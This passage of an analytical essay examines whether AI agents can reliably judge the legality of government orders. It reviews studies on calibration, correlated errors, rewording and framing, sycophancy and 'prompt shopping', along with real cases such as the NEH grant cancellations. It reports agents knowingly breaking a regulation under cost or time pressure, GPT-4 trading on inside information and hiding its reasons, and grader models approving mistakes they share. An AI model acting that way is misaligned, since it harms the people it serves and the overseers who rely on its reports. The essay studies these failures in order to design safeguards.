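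Thresholds also transfer poorly from one kind of question to another. Brom used English messages to set a threshold for Jev, aiming for 95% accuracy among the accepted answers. Jev met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the same task. A threshold that works for orders about free speech might likewise fail for orders about searches, and an agency would have to test the two separately to find out.

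An overall calibration score can hide such a failure. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each of 1,000 legal questions. It gets 95% of the 900 routine ones right, but only half of the 100 constitutional ones. Its overall accuracy is 90.5% and its ECE is 0.045, which looks good, although its confidence on constitutional questions is 45 percentage points too high. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) found this type of gap in general knowledge, where models were much worse calibrated on questions tied to a particular language than on general ones.

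### Recognising ambiguous texts

A model may need to recognise when a text has no clear meaning, which is a different skill from getting the meaning right. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on eight cases in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had said whether a text was ambiguous. The texts came from statutes, regulations, contracts and a treaty, but none came from the Constitution. For each case, Scher wrote a yes-or-no question about the text's meaning, had another model reword it 100 times, and asked GPT-4 Turbo for a confidence between 0 (no) and 100 (yes). Scher calculated an average from the model's output probabilities and took an average near 0 or 100 to mean that the text was clear.

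GPT-4 Turbo's findings differed from the court majority's in four of the eight cases. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 16% to 84%. The model is also from 2023, so current models may do better.

The cases in which the model was almost certain are more informative. There were five, and its answer was "yes" in each.

| Question | Court majority |
|---|---|
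| Did a man who dragged his victim about 40 feet into a cornfield "abduct" her? | Clearly yes |
| Does a statute on acting officials cover only duties that nobody else may perform? | Clearly yes, though two judges found the text ambiguous |
| In a tax statute, does "on the date of the decedent's death" apply to both verbs before it? | Clearly no, though one judge found the text ambiguous |
| Does selling partners' crops count as "farming activity"? | Ambiguous; the court accepted the agency's reading, which was yes |
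| Can a pistol loaded with 17 rounds take a "large capacity magazine"? | Ambiguous; the court accepted the sentencing commission's definition |

The court and the model both found the text clear and gave it the same meaning in only two of the five cases. In the tax case, both found the text clear but read it in opposite ways. The model's near-certainty was therefore a poor sign that judges would find the text clear. Scher also describes an experiment by Arbel and Hoffman in which language models repeatedly read a loan agreement as excluding early repayment, while the court that heard the dispute had found the agreement ambiguous.

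In the other three cases, the model's average fell between 30 and 70. The court found one of those texts ambiguous and two clear. One of the clear texts was a statute that defined a law enforcement officer as someone with the power to "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests", and the question was whether airport security staff qualified. Scher thinks GPT-4 Turbo read the list as if an officer needed all three powers. The other was an extradition treaty. Scher's question quoted only two words of it, whereas the judges had compared other parts of the treaty and similar agreements, so the model's disagreement with the court may be due more to the question than to the model. In all three cases, the model's answers also jumped between 0, 50 and 100 as the wording changed, which the averages don't show.

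The court's rulings aren't a perfect answer key, because its judges disagreed in three of the eight cases. Scher's results still suggest that an agent shouldn't infer from its confidence in an answer that the legal question is settled.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law to measure how much the models' mistakes overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

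The best model was right on 90.5% of the questions, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. But the average model was right on about 75%, so the vote did much better than a typical model, and an agency may have no reliable way to tell in advance which model is best at judging its orders. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help therefore seems too strong. Still, if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. By the rough formula for effective votes, the 15 models were worth about three independent ones.

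Unanimity was a much better sign that an answer was right. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all 15 were wrong on five. A unanimous answer was therefore right at least 95% of the time, even if the models all chose the same wrong option on those five. But they were unanimous on only about a third of the questions.

Of the questions that every model got wrong, one depended on a document that the models hadn't seen, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed doctrine. Another was a constitutional question about the composition of Congress, and the right answer was "none of the above". As in Demir's experiment, the models seem to have been more likely to choose a specific wrong answer than "none of the above".

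Larger, general tests show the same overlap in mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

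Using models from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company shared only about two percentage points more of their wrong answers than two from different companies on the first leaderboard, and about seven points more on the second. Accuracy was a bigger problem, because the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. This may be partly because accurate models get most of the sound questions right, so faulty questions make up a larger share of their errors.

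Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They started from a formula that asks how often two models are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 94%, then $k$ is 0.12 divided by 0.18, or about 0.67. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the models' output probabilities. By the refined measure, more capable models made more similar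 mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that, across nine grader models, models gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B graded a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If a government uses a second model to check an agent's legal reasoning, the second model may approve mistakes that it would have made itself.

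Forecasting errors overlap even more. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

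A second opinion can still be useful if it comes from a different type of system. Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if the decision model pplx-decider chose the same one. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Running both models cost about 1% more than running Gemini alone.

On some legal questions, models disagree too much. In a study that Scher reports, Jonathan Choi asked eight models about the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. The models agreed barely more often than chance (a score of 0.051), while 1,007 people answering the same questions agreed noticeably more (0.285). A panel of models could therefore split over a word that most people understand in the same way, and so make a clear violation look arguable. This result is compatible with the evidence that models share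 mistakes, because most of the other tests used questions with one accepted answer, while Choi's were about the limits of everyday words.

Models might also agree because they share a style of judging. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of both GPT-4o and law students in the same experiment, but sympathy did not. Professional judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o "a formalist judge", and their attempts to prompt it into deciding more like the professional judges failed.

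They tested only one model, so other models may not share this tendency. However, Scher also thought GPT-4 Turbo read texts too rigidly. Formalism could keep an AI from wrongly refusing Order C, the taking of a house for a road. But it would be dangerous when no court has ruled on an abuse. Before *Hope v. Pelzer*, for example, a panel of formalist models might have unanimously allowed prison guards to use the hitching post.

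## Experiments: does rewording or reframing a question change the answer?

Researchers wrote the questions in most of the experiments described so far, but in a government the question will usually come from the official who wants the order carried out. That official can choose words that make refusal less likely. Even when the official has no such aim, the agent's verdict shouldn't depend on whether the request says "analyse" or "study".

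But an agent can't ignore every difference between two requests, because some change the legal question. The table applies this to Order B, the analysis of all residents' movements from purchased phone location data.

| Change to the request | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Use synonyms, or list the possible answers in a different order | Give the same answer |
| Ask a question that assumes the programme is lawful | Give the same answer |
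| Add that the agency's lawyers have approved it | Change little, unless it can read their reasons |
| Add the title of the official giving the order | Consider whether that official has the authority, but not treat the title as relevant to whether buying the data is a search |
| Leave out that the data cover every resident | Ask whose data they are |
| Split the work into several small requests | Judge the programme as a whole |
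| Add that every resident has consented | Probably change its answer |

Synonyms and reordered answers are harmless rewording. A leading question, a claim of legal approval, a title, a missing fact and an order split into parts are slanted framing, because each can push an agent towards compliance while the government's plan stays the same. But consent changes what the government is doing to people, so an agent that gave the same answer to every version of Order B, with or without consent, would be consistent without judging the order.

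### Paraphrases by the thousand

In 2024 the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that courts use language models to interpret contracts. They illustrated the idea with five disputes and 20 machine-written paraphrases of each. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), Jonathan Choi (2025) then had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute and found that various models' answers were highly sensitive to wording.

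Twenty paraphrases will expose a very unstable answer but can easily miss a slightly unstable one. If a model changes its verdict on 30% of wordings, the chance that 20 paraphrases all get the same verdict is below 0.1%. If it changes its verdict on only 3%, the chance is 54%.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi reported how widely the models' probabilities varied but not how often the verdict changed. Using Choi's results for GPT-4.1, they calculated that the verdict changed on at most 3% of the paraphrases in two of the five disputes and on between 2% and 9% in a third. In the last two, it changed on somewhere between 28% and 52%.

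All five disputes came from hard-fought appeals, so a coin toss may be a fair response to some of them. An agent that was stable on clear orders and unstable on arguable ones would be useful. But Arbel and Hoffman also found that Choi's two ways of measuring confidence gave very different results. In one dispute, the model's word probabilities implied that its verdict changed on at least 28% of paraphrases, while the other measure implied at most 3.5%. A developer might treat that question as open or settled depending on which measure they used.

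The paraphrases may explain some of the changes in the answers. Purushothama and colleagues note that Claude's versions sometimes altered the wording substantially, and a model isn't making a mistake if it changes its answer because the question's meaning changed.

Arbel and Hoffman add that people's answers vary too. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged the ordinary meaning of disputed words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the human average, and the three models' answers were about 20 to 24 points from it. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects models to match average opinion exactly, but it doesn't show that people change their answers when someone rewords the question. A lawyer who disagrees with most colleagues about Order B might still give the same answer to all 2,000 versions of it.

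### Nine forms of one question

Purushothama and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. They put each of the 138 insurance disputes from the survey by Waldon and colleagues to 15 models in nine forms, keeping the facts and the policy the same. In the plainest form, they asked whether the policy covered the loss, "yes or no". In others, they reversed this to "no or yes", asked whether the policy did *not* cover the loss, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two options in either order.

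The table gives results for five of the models, calculated partly from the study's counts. The third column is the share of answers that differed from the model's most common verdict on that dispute. The last column shows how much of the variation in human answers the model's probabilities could explain, using the form of question that worked best, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Model | Disputes with one verdict on all nine forms | Answers against the model's own majority | Best fit with human readers ($R^2$) |
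|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 of 138 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B (instruction-tuned) | 0 of 138 | 29% | 0.52 |
| Ministral 8B | 1 of 138 | 30% | 0.27 |
| Llama 8B (instruction-tuned) | 3 of 138 | 23% | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 | 0 of 138 | 37% | 0.01 |
| All 15 models | 9 of 2,070 | 32% | |

If every answer had been a coin toss, about eight of the 2,070 results would have been unanimous, and 36% of answers would have gone against the majority. The models did hardly better overall, but they weren't answering at random. On the plainest question, six of the 15 gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 disputes, including three that gave it in all 138. A model that always says yes will contradict itself when the question is reversed, agreeing both that a loss is covered and that it isn't.

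Some of these questions would confuse people too, such as whether they disagree that a loss is not covered. But even when the researchers left out the four most troublesome forms, verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases.

The scoring may also exaggerate the problem. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that performance varied much less between prompts when another model read and graded the answers, and concluded that modern models are more robust than earlier tests suggested. Purushothama and colleagues scored each model by the probability of the first word of its answer, but they compared these probabilities with the written answers by hand and found the probabilities more reliable.

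GPT-4 was also the only commercial model they tested, and it dates from 2023. They describe a follow-up study in which Petersen and colleagues (2026) found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which describes the same line of research, reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than small ones but can still give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. Harmless rewording is therefore probably a smaller problem for a government using a current model than the table suggests.

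Agreement with human readers has been slower to improve, and Petersen and colleagues found it lacking even in GPT-5. In the earlier study, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes, but only with a cutoff the researchers had chosen using the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. The policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water". Only 17% of people thought it covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

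Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, is more optimistic and found that leading models predicted how far people would agree about a text as well as judges did, but no better. However, Solan and colleagues' experiment suggests that judges are poor at this. Waldon and colleagues also tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on their disputes, and it too overestimated agreement. A few worked examples reduced the error, which may help a developer who wants an agent to forecast how lawyers would divide over an order.

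### The same words, a different answer

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked commercial models to read a summary of a court case, reason about it, and decide which side should win. They found significant instability even when the model and prompt stayed the same, according to Purushothama and colleagues. Arbel and Hoffman cite another study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs, even under settings meant to remove randomness.

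In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the question was whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline had been "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word, then asked whether the trampoline counted, and the answer was yes. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein asked GPT-3.5 the same two questions, and the answer was no.

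They traced the difference to chance variation in the model's first answer. If its definition of landscaping ended with "other features", the model was three times as likely to count the trampoline as to exclude it. If the definition included "ordinary meaning", the model was less likely to count it. An agent that writes out its reasoning before judging an order could be swayed in the same way by a phrase in its own first paragraph.

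Irrelevant facts also affected the answers. One question was whether, under a prenuptial agreement, a marriage had ended when the wife first filed for divorce or when she filed again years later. When the researchers swapped the spouses' names, Jennie and Mark, the chance that GPT-4 Turbo would immediately choose the second filing rose from 18% to 49%. Switching to a later version of an OpenAI model also changed the odds in this dispute, from more than 100 to one for the second filing to more than two to one for the first.

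Grimmelmann and colleagues use such results to describe two gaps. The reliability gap is that small, irrelevant changes can alter the answer. The epistemic gap is that a consistent answer may still measure the wrong thing. For example, asking a huge number of cereal buyers how hot the sun is would give a precise average, but not the sun's actual temperature. Fixing the model, settings and wording narrows the reliability gap, but each arbitrary choice makes the epistemic gap harder to close, because somebody has to explain why that choice gives the right answer and another doesn't.

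Most of the models in these examples are several generations old, but the second gap doesn't depend on a model's age. Arbel and Hoffman try to close it in their main reply. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document, so the predictions could be checked against a known answer. Ordinary people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. Models from different developers, given different prompts, kept returning the same answer. When the researchers rewrote other terms of a contract, the predictions moved in the direction the changes implied.

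This is good evidence that models can infer what a contract's parties agreed, and that their answers respond to the text. The test is harder to apply to a government order. The hidden clause provides a known answer to check the model against, and there is no equivalent for a question like whether the government may buy everyone's location data. A developer could hide the result of a decided case instead, but this would test court prediction, which has the problems already described.

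### Does confidence survive rewording?

An agent with a probability threshold also needs its confidence to stay stable. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using four sets of factual questions, none about law. They kept each question fixed, worded the instructions in ten ways, and compared the confidence scores whenever the model gave an equivalent answer. Most methods were very stable. When a model stated its confidence, the figure typically varied by only one or two percentage points on the two question sets reported in most detail.

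The stated figures also barely changed when the answer did. The researchers had each model answer the same question ten times. Stated confidence differed by only three to seven points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. A model that behaved this way might call Order B unconstitutional in one session and lawful in the next, and give about 90% confidence each time, in which case at least one of those figures must be badly wrong.

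Stated confidence on PopQA, one of the question sets, varied by only about two points between wordings, but it was inaccurate, with an expected calibration error of 0.61. A developer who tested only whether confidence stayed the same across wordings would have missed this inaccuracy.

Asking the model whether its own answer was true, and reading the probability it gave to "True", worked somewhat better. The gap in confidence between conflicting answers was then 18 to 25 points larger than the gap between matching ones. A developer can run a simpler check by asking the model, in separate sessions, for the probability that an order is unconstitutional and the probability that it is constitutional. If the two add up to much more than 100%, the agent shouldn't rely on either.

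### Claims of approval and other slants

Language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study that found it consistently in five AI assistants and traced it to training on people's ratings of answers. An official who wants Order B carried out could exploit this by mentioning that counsel has approved it.

An official's claim that lawyers approved an order deserves some weight, but usually not much. Suppose an agency's lawyers approve 95% of the lawful orders they review and 60% of the unconstitutional ones. If an agent thinks an order is 80% likely to be unconstitutional, real approval should lower that to about 72%. An unsupported claim of approval should lower it less, because the official may have invented or exaggerated it. An agent that dropped to 20% would be deferring to the official well beyond what the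 evidence supports.

Asking for an answer under one interpretive method can have a similar effect. In the earlier invented example, Order B's probability of being unconstitutional ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 across five methods, so an official could get the answer they want by choosing the method, even if the model applies it faithfully. A lawyer can reasonably ask how an originalist would see the order, but the agent shouldn't rely on that answer alone when deciding whether to refuse.

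Missing facts and orders split between agents are harder to deal with, because an agent may have no sign that anything is wrong. A request only to buy a set of commercial data looks like an ordinary purchase. Another agent that draws maps from the data may not be told where the data came from. Rewording either request wouldn't reveal that both tasks serve a surveillance programme. The agents would need a shared record of related tasks and a rule that they establish certain facts before acting, such as whose data they are handling and which statute allows it.

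An agent's explanation may not reveal what influenced it, either. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which researchers planted hints in questions, and reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time in most settings. If an official's title changed the agent's answer, its written reasons might still discuss only precedent. Asking again without the title is a better test of whether the title mattered.

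### Does an agent that knows a rule follow it?

All of this concerns the agent's opinion of an order, but an agent can recognise that an act is illegal and do it anyway. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants for a simulated company that wanted toner cartridges and told the agent to keep costs down. Three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged about $3,000, and two certified suppliers charged more than $5,000. The agent's instructions described a state regulation on such purchases, and the study varied the wording and the penalty.

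| Model | Rule stated as a requirement, no fine mentioned | Rule stated as a requirement, small and unlikely fine | Rule described neutrally, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

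The figures show how often each agent chose a certified supplier. Ten of the 12 models always did so when the prompt stated the rule as a requirement without mentioning penalties. Adding a small fine and a low chance of an audit made several of them comply less often, and Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell the most. The fine was no larger than the saving, so breaking the rule was cheaper. Each percentage is based on at most 25 trials, but a fall from 100% to 34% is too large to be due to chance.

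Gemini acted like Holmes's "bad man", who follows the law only to avoid penalties. Since penalties for officials are weak, these results suggest that some models need extra training before a government could rely on them to refuse illegal orders.

Pressure from inside the company also lowered compliance. When the prompt gave a manager's general permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. A company policy of putting cost first lowered compliance even more reliably. A manager or board can't waive a state regulation, just as an agency head can't waive the Fourth Amendment.

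Time pressure was the most effective tactic that employees used in conversation. When the rule was described neutrally, the fine was small and the agents had no general instruction to obey the law, it reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Blunt claims of authority were less effective, apparently because the models identified them as challenges to the rule. Telling the agents to obey all laws whatever a user asked raised compliance under most tactics, but under time pressure only Qwen returned to full compliance. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to a human reviewer. That is sensible when the request is for toner, but in a real emergency the reviewer would have to be available immediately.

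Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. The neutral description announced a regulation without an explicit command, so an agent might reasonably have been unsure what the regulation required. In a third version, certification was explicitly not mandatory, yet the researchers still counted buying from an uncertified supplier as non-compliance. The main result, that compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% between models, combines all three versions. The study also excluded trials in which the agent didn't name a supplier, although stopping to ask a question may be the right response when the law is unclear.

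Still, in 96% of 6,743 purchases from uncertified suppliers, the agent mentioned the regulation in its reasons, usually acknowledging the rule and then explaining why it was overriding it. Okamoto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure from its manager, traded illegally on inside information and then hid its reasons. A strong prohibition reduced the deception but didn't end it.

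An agent that scores well on legal questions may therefore still carry out an illegal order. As a precaution, a separate model that isn't responsible for finishing the task could judge the order, and ordinary software could block the action if the verdict was "clearly unconstitutional". The agent doing the task could not then weigh the verdict against a deadline.

Asking again may also help. In the purchasing test, agents that had chosen a certified supplier mostly kept that choice when neutrally asked to double-check, while agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves. The least compliant model, GLM, did the opposite.

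### Stability as a check on clarity

An agent should not call an order clearly unconstitutional if the model's verdict changes when someone replaces a word with a synonym. To test for this, a developer can have the system first reduce the request to its facts, leaving out titles, opinions and claims of urgency. The system then writes several dozen neutral versions, some asking whether the order is constitutional and others whether it is unconstitutional, and puts each to the model in a new session. By the arithmetic used earlier for test cases, 60 matching verdicts would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of such wordings change the answer.

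The system should also try a few versions that change a fact. Order A closes a newspaper for criticising the president. A changed version might close the newspaper's printing works because the building is on fire. If the model's answer is still "clearly unconstitutional", it is probably reacting to the word "newspaper".

An order should go to a human lawyer if the agent's verdict on it changes when the question is reworded or reframed. If the agent instead took the change as proof that the order was arguable, and carried out arguable orders, an official could get a clearly unconstitutional order past it by wording the order confusingly.

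The system must also limit retries. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone keeps rewording a question until the model gives the desired answer. If each new wording independently had a 3% chance of turning a refusal into compliance, an official who tried 50 wordings would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The agent should keep a record of refused orders and treat a reworded version as the same order.

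A model can give the same answer to every wording of a question and still be wrong, so stability is weaker evidence of a correct answer than instability is of a problem. When asked the plainest question, one version of Llama in the insurance study gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes, although most human readers disagreed with it in 84 of them. More capable models can also share a consistent bias. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers generally resembled people's, but they varied less and appeared to favour governments and corporations more. Most differences were moderate, but on a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. A model with such a bias could approve an abusive detention order however the question was worded, and a panel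 of similar models would probably agree with it.

Arbel and Hoffman's experiment with hidden contract terms suggests where stable mistakes are most likely. The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from knowing how such deals usually look, and a third from the language of the particular contract. A model that judges government orders in the same way will be most accurate on routine ones. It may be consistently wrong about an order that no government has given before, especially if someone has written it to look like an ordinary purchase of data.

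## Reports from use: government tasks, contracts and developers' rules

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), many with the help of ChatGPT. Two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending, chose the grants. Thirteen months later a federal judge in New York ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. The ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), uses emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what the two staff members did.

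Trump had told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH employees rated each grant for its connection to DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cancel among those the employees had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

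ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of plastics and building codes, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. Fox combined these answers with the employees' ratings to make the lists of grants to cancel. The government could not name one grant that he kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer.

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) overstates the role of ChatGPT's answers by treating them as the basis for all the cancellations. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that staff cancelled as DEI, and NEH employees had already flagged some of these. Staff cancelled the other grants because the Biden administration had awarded them.

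McMahon held that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. They punished grant holders for a viewpoint, which she called "a textbook example" of what the First Amendment forbids. They were based on race, religion and sex, in breach of the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. Fox had testified, for instance, that the Colfax film counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". And DOGE had no power over the grants, because Congress had given that power to the NEH's chair.

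Fox asked ChatGPT only to sort grants, and his prompt didn't mention that a yes could end a grant. A refusal threshold of 95%, or even 10%, would have made no difference, because ChatGPT had no order to apply it to. The constitutional violation lay in what the staff did with the answers, since sorting grants by subject is lawful in itself and a historian of the NEH might ask the same question.

A check is better placed on the act that affects people, because an assistant that demanded to know the purpose of every spreadsheet would be very tiresome. Here that act was sending the termination notices, which Fox did himself from an address outside the NEH. An agent told to send them would have had much more information than ChatGPT did. The lists had a column headed "DEI Rationale". The notices carried the typed signature of the acting chair, Michael McDonald, but someone else had typed it. McDonald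 had written to Fox that "it's your decision" whether to cancel, although the law gave that decision to McDonald.

McDonald's objections show that people can miss the constitutional question too. He didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT, but he could see that some of the explanations made no sense. He asked DOGE staff to spare grants with no DEI component, and they refused. His email disputed how the staff had sorted the grants but didn't question whether the government could cancel a grant for its viewpoint.

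When the staff carried out the order, it may not have been clearly unconstitutional on free speech grounds. The government argued that it doesn't have to pay for every kind of speech, and the Supreme Court has let Congress limit what grants may fund. McMahon answered that Congress had set no such limit here and had told the NEH to support work on the country's diversity. A careful agent might still have sent the free speech question to a lawyer. DOGE's lack of power was easier to see, since the president's own orders gave it an advisory role.

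Yet in an early ruling in 2025, McMahon found that the grant holders would probably win on free speech but hadn't shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked power. She changed her mind after the government had to disclose how the staff had worked. An agent inside the agency could have had those facts from the start, which is one advantage it has over a court.

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any choice based on viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because the staff had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. By the same reasoning, an official probably couldn't escape blame by citing a model's assessment that an order was lawful.

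Her judgment requires the government to withdraw the notices, but it does not require immediate payment of the grants. Some grant holders had taken unpaid leave or turned down other work, and a ruling a year later could not restore the time they had lost.

### A chatbot's opinion of a boat strike

No one asked ChatGPT about the law when it took part in an unlawful act. In the best-known report of a military chatbot judging an order, the chatbot answered a legal question and had no task to carry out.

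The War Department (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, launched a platform called GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. Soon afterwards, someone who claimed to work at the Pentagon posted on Reddit a screenshot of an exchange with the chatbot. According to Futurism, the user described a hypothetical commander who orders a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, sees two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and orders a second missile "to blow up the survivors". The user asked whether any of this violated Defense Department policy. The chatbot replied that it did, called the second order "unambiguously illegal", and said a service member would have to disobey it.

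The chatbot answered correctly and firmly, but the question was about as easy as questions on military orders get. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order, so the model may have been repeating a standard example. The user also asked about department policy, not the constitution, and the only evidence of the exchange is an anonymous screenshot.

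The user's wording also presented disputed facts as settled. The user was plainly alluding to a real attack on 2 September 2025. The *Washington Post* had reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a spoken order to kill everybody on board. The admiral in charge told lawmakers that he had received no such order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Admiral Denies 'Kill All' Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025). Anderson and Orpett (2025), in *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike*, argued that the attack raised serious legal concerns even without such an order.

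An agent asked to help with a real second strike would probably not be told that the purpose was to kill survivors. The request might describe the target as a floating wreck with cargo still aboard and leave out the people. As in the framing experiments, the answer could depend on how the facts are described. The screenshot therefore shows that a model can recognise a manifestly unlawful order when someone describes it honestly, but not how the same model would respond to the order itself.

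### "All lawful purposes"

A contract dispute in early 2026 concerned orders that are much less clear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, reports that in February 2026 Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", without the company's own restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

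The Pentagon argued that future combat is unpredictable, that a restriction built into a model might block something urgent, and that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military fights. This resembles the argument for letting elected officials act on their own view of an open legal question. The Internet Governance Project has some sympathy with the Pentagon's argument and thinks controls inside a model are often too crude to account for context. For example, it reports that a restriction around the word "pathogen" hindered the government's own disease researchers.

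Anthropic argued that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do with purchased data. The company asked for a clause against bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The company complained that the proposed compromise wording would have let the military set the safeguards aside at will.

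The two sides disagreed about acts that are only arguably unlawful, not about whether Claude should help with clearly unlawful ones. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer explains why a "lawful purposes" clause restricts little in such cases. Someone who uses a product for an arguably illegal purpose hasn't clearly broken the clause. In commercial law, courts have decided enough cases that they can often say what the clause rules out. There are few decisions in national security, partly because it is hard to find anyone who can sue. Nobody has been injured before an attack happens, and afterwards a court may decide that the question is political and decline to rule.

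The lawyer calls a position arguable if prominent scholars or the president's own lawyers have put it forward, even when he thinks it is wrong. By that standard, he believes it wouldn't be clearly illegal to station autonomous drones around the world with orders to attack a country's leader whenever the software determined that this was in America's interest, though he thinks it should be illegal. A rule against clear violations could therefore prohibit much less if a memo from the president's lawyers is enough to make an order arguable.

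He also considers a system that uses commercial databases and drones to build a profile of every undocumented immigrant. He thinks it would "certainly" violate the Fourth Amendment if used on citizens, but he isn't sure the amendment would protect undocumented immigrants from it. His certainty about citizens contrasts with scholars' disagreement over Order B. The drones make the system more intrusive, but he may also be overestimating how many lawyers agree with him, as the judges in the insurance survey did.

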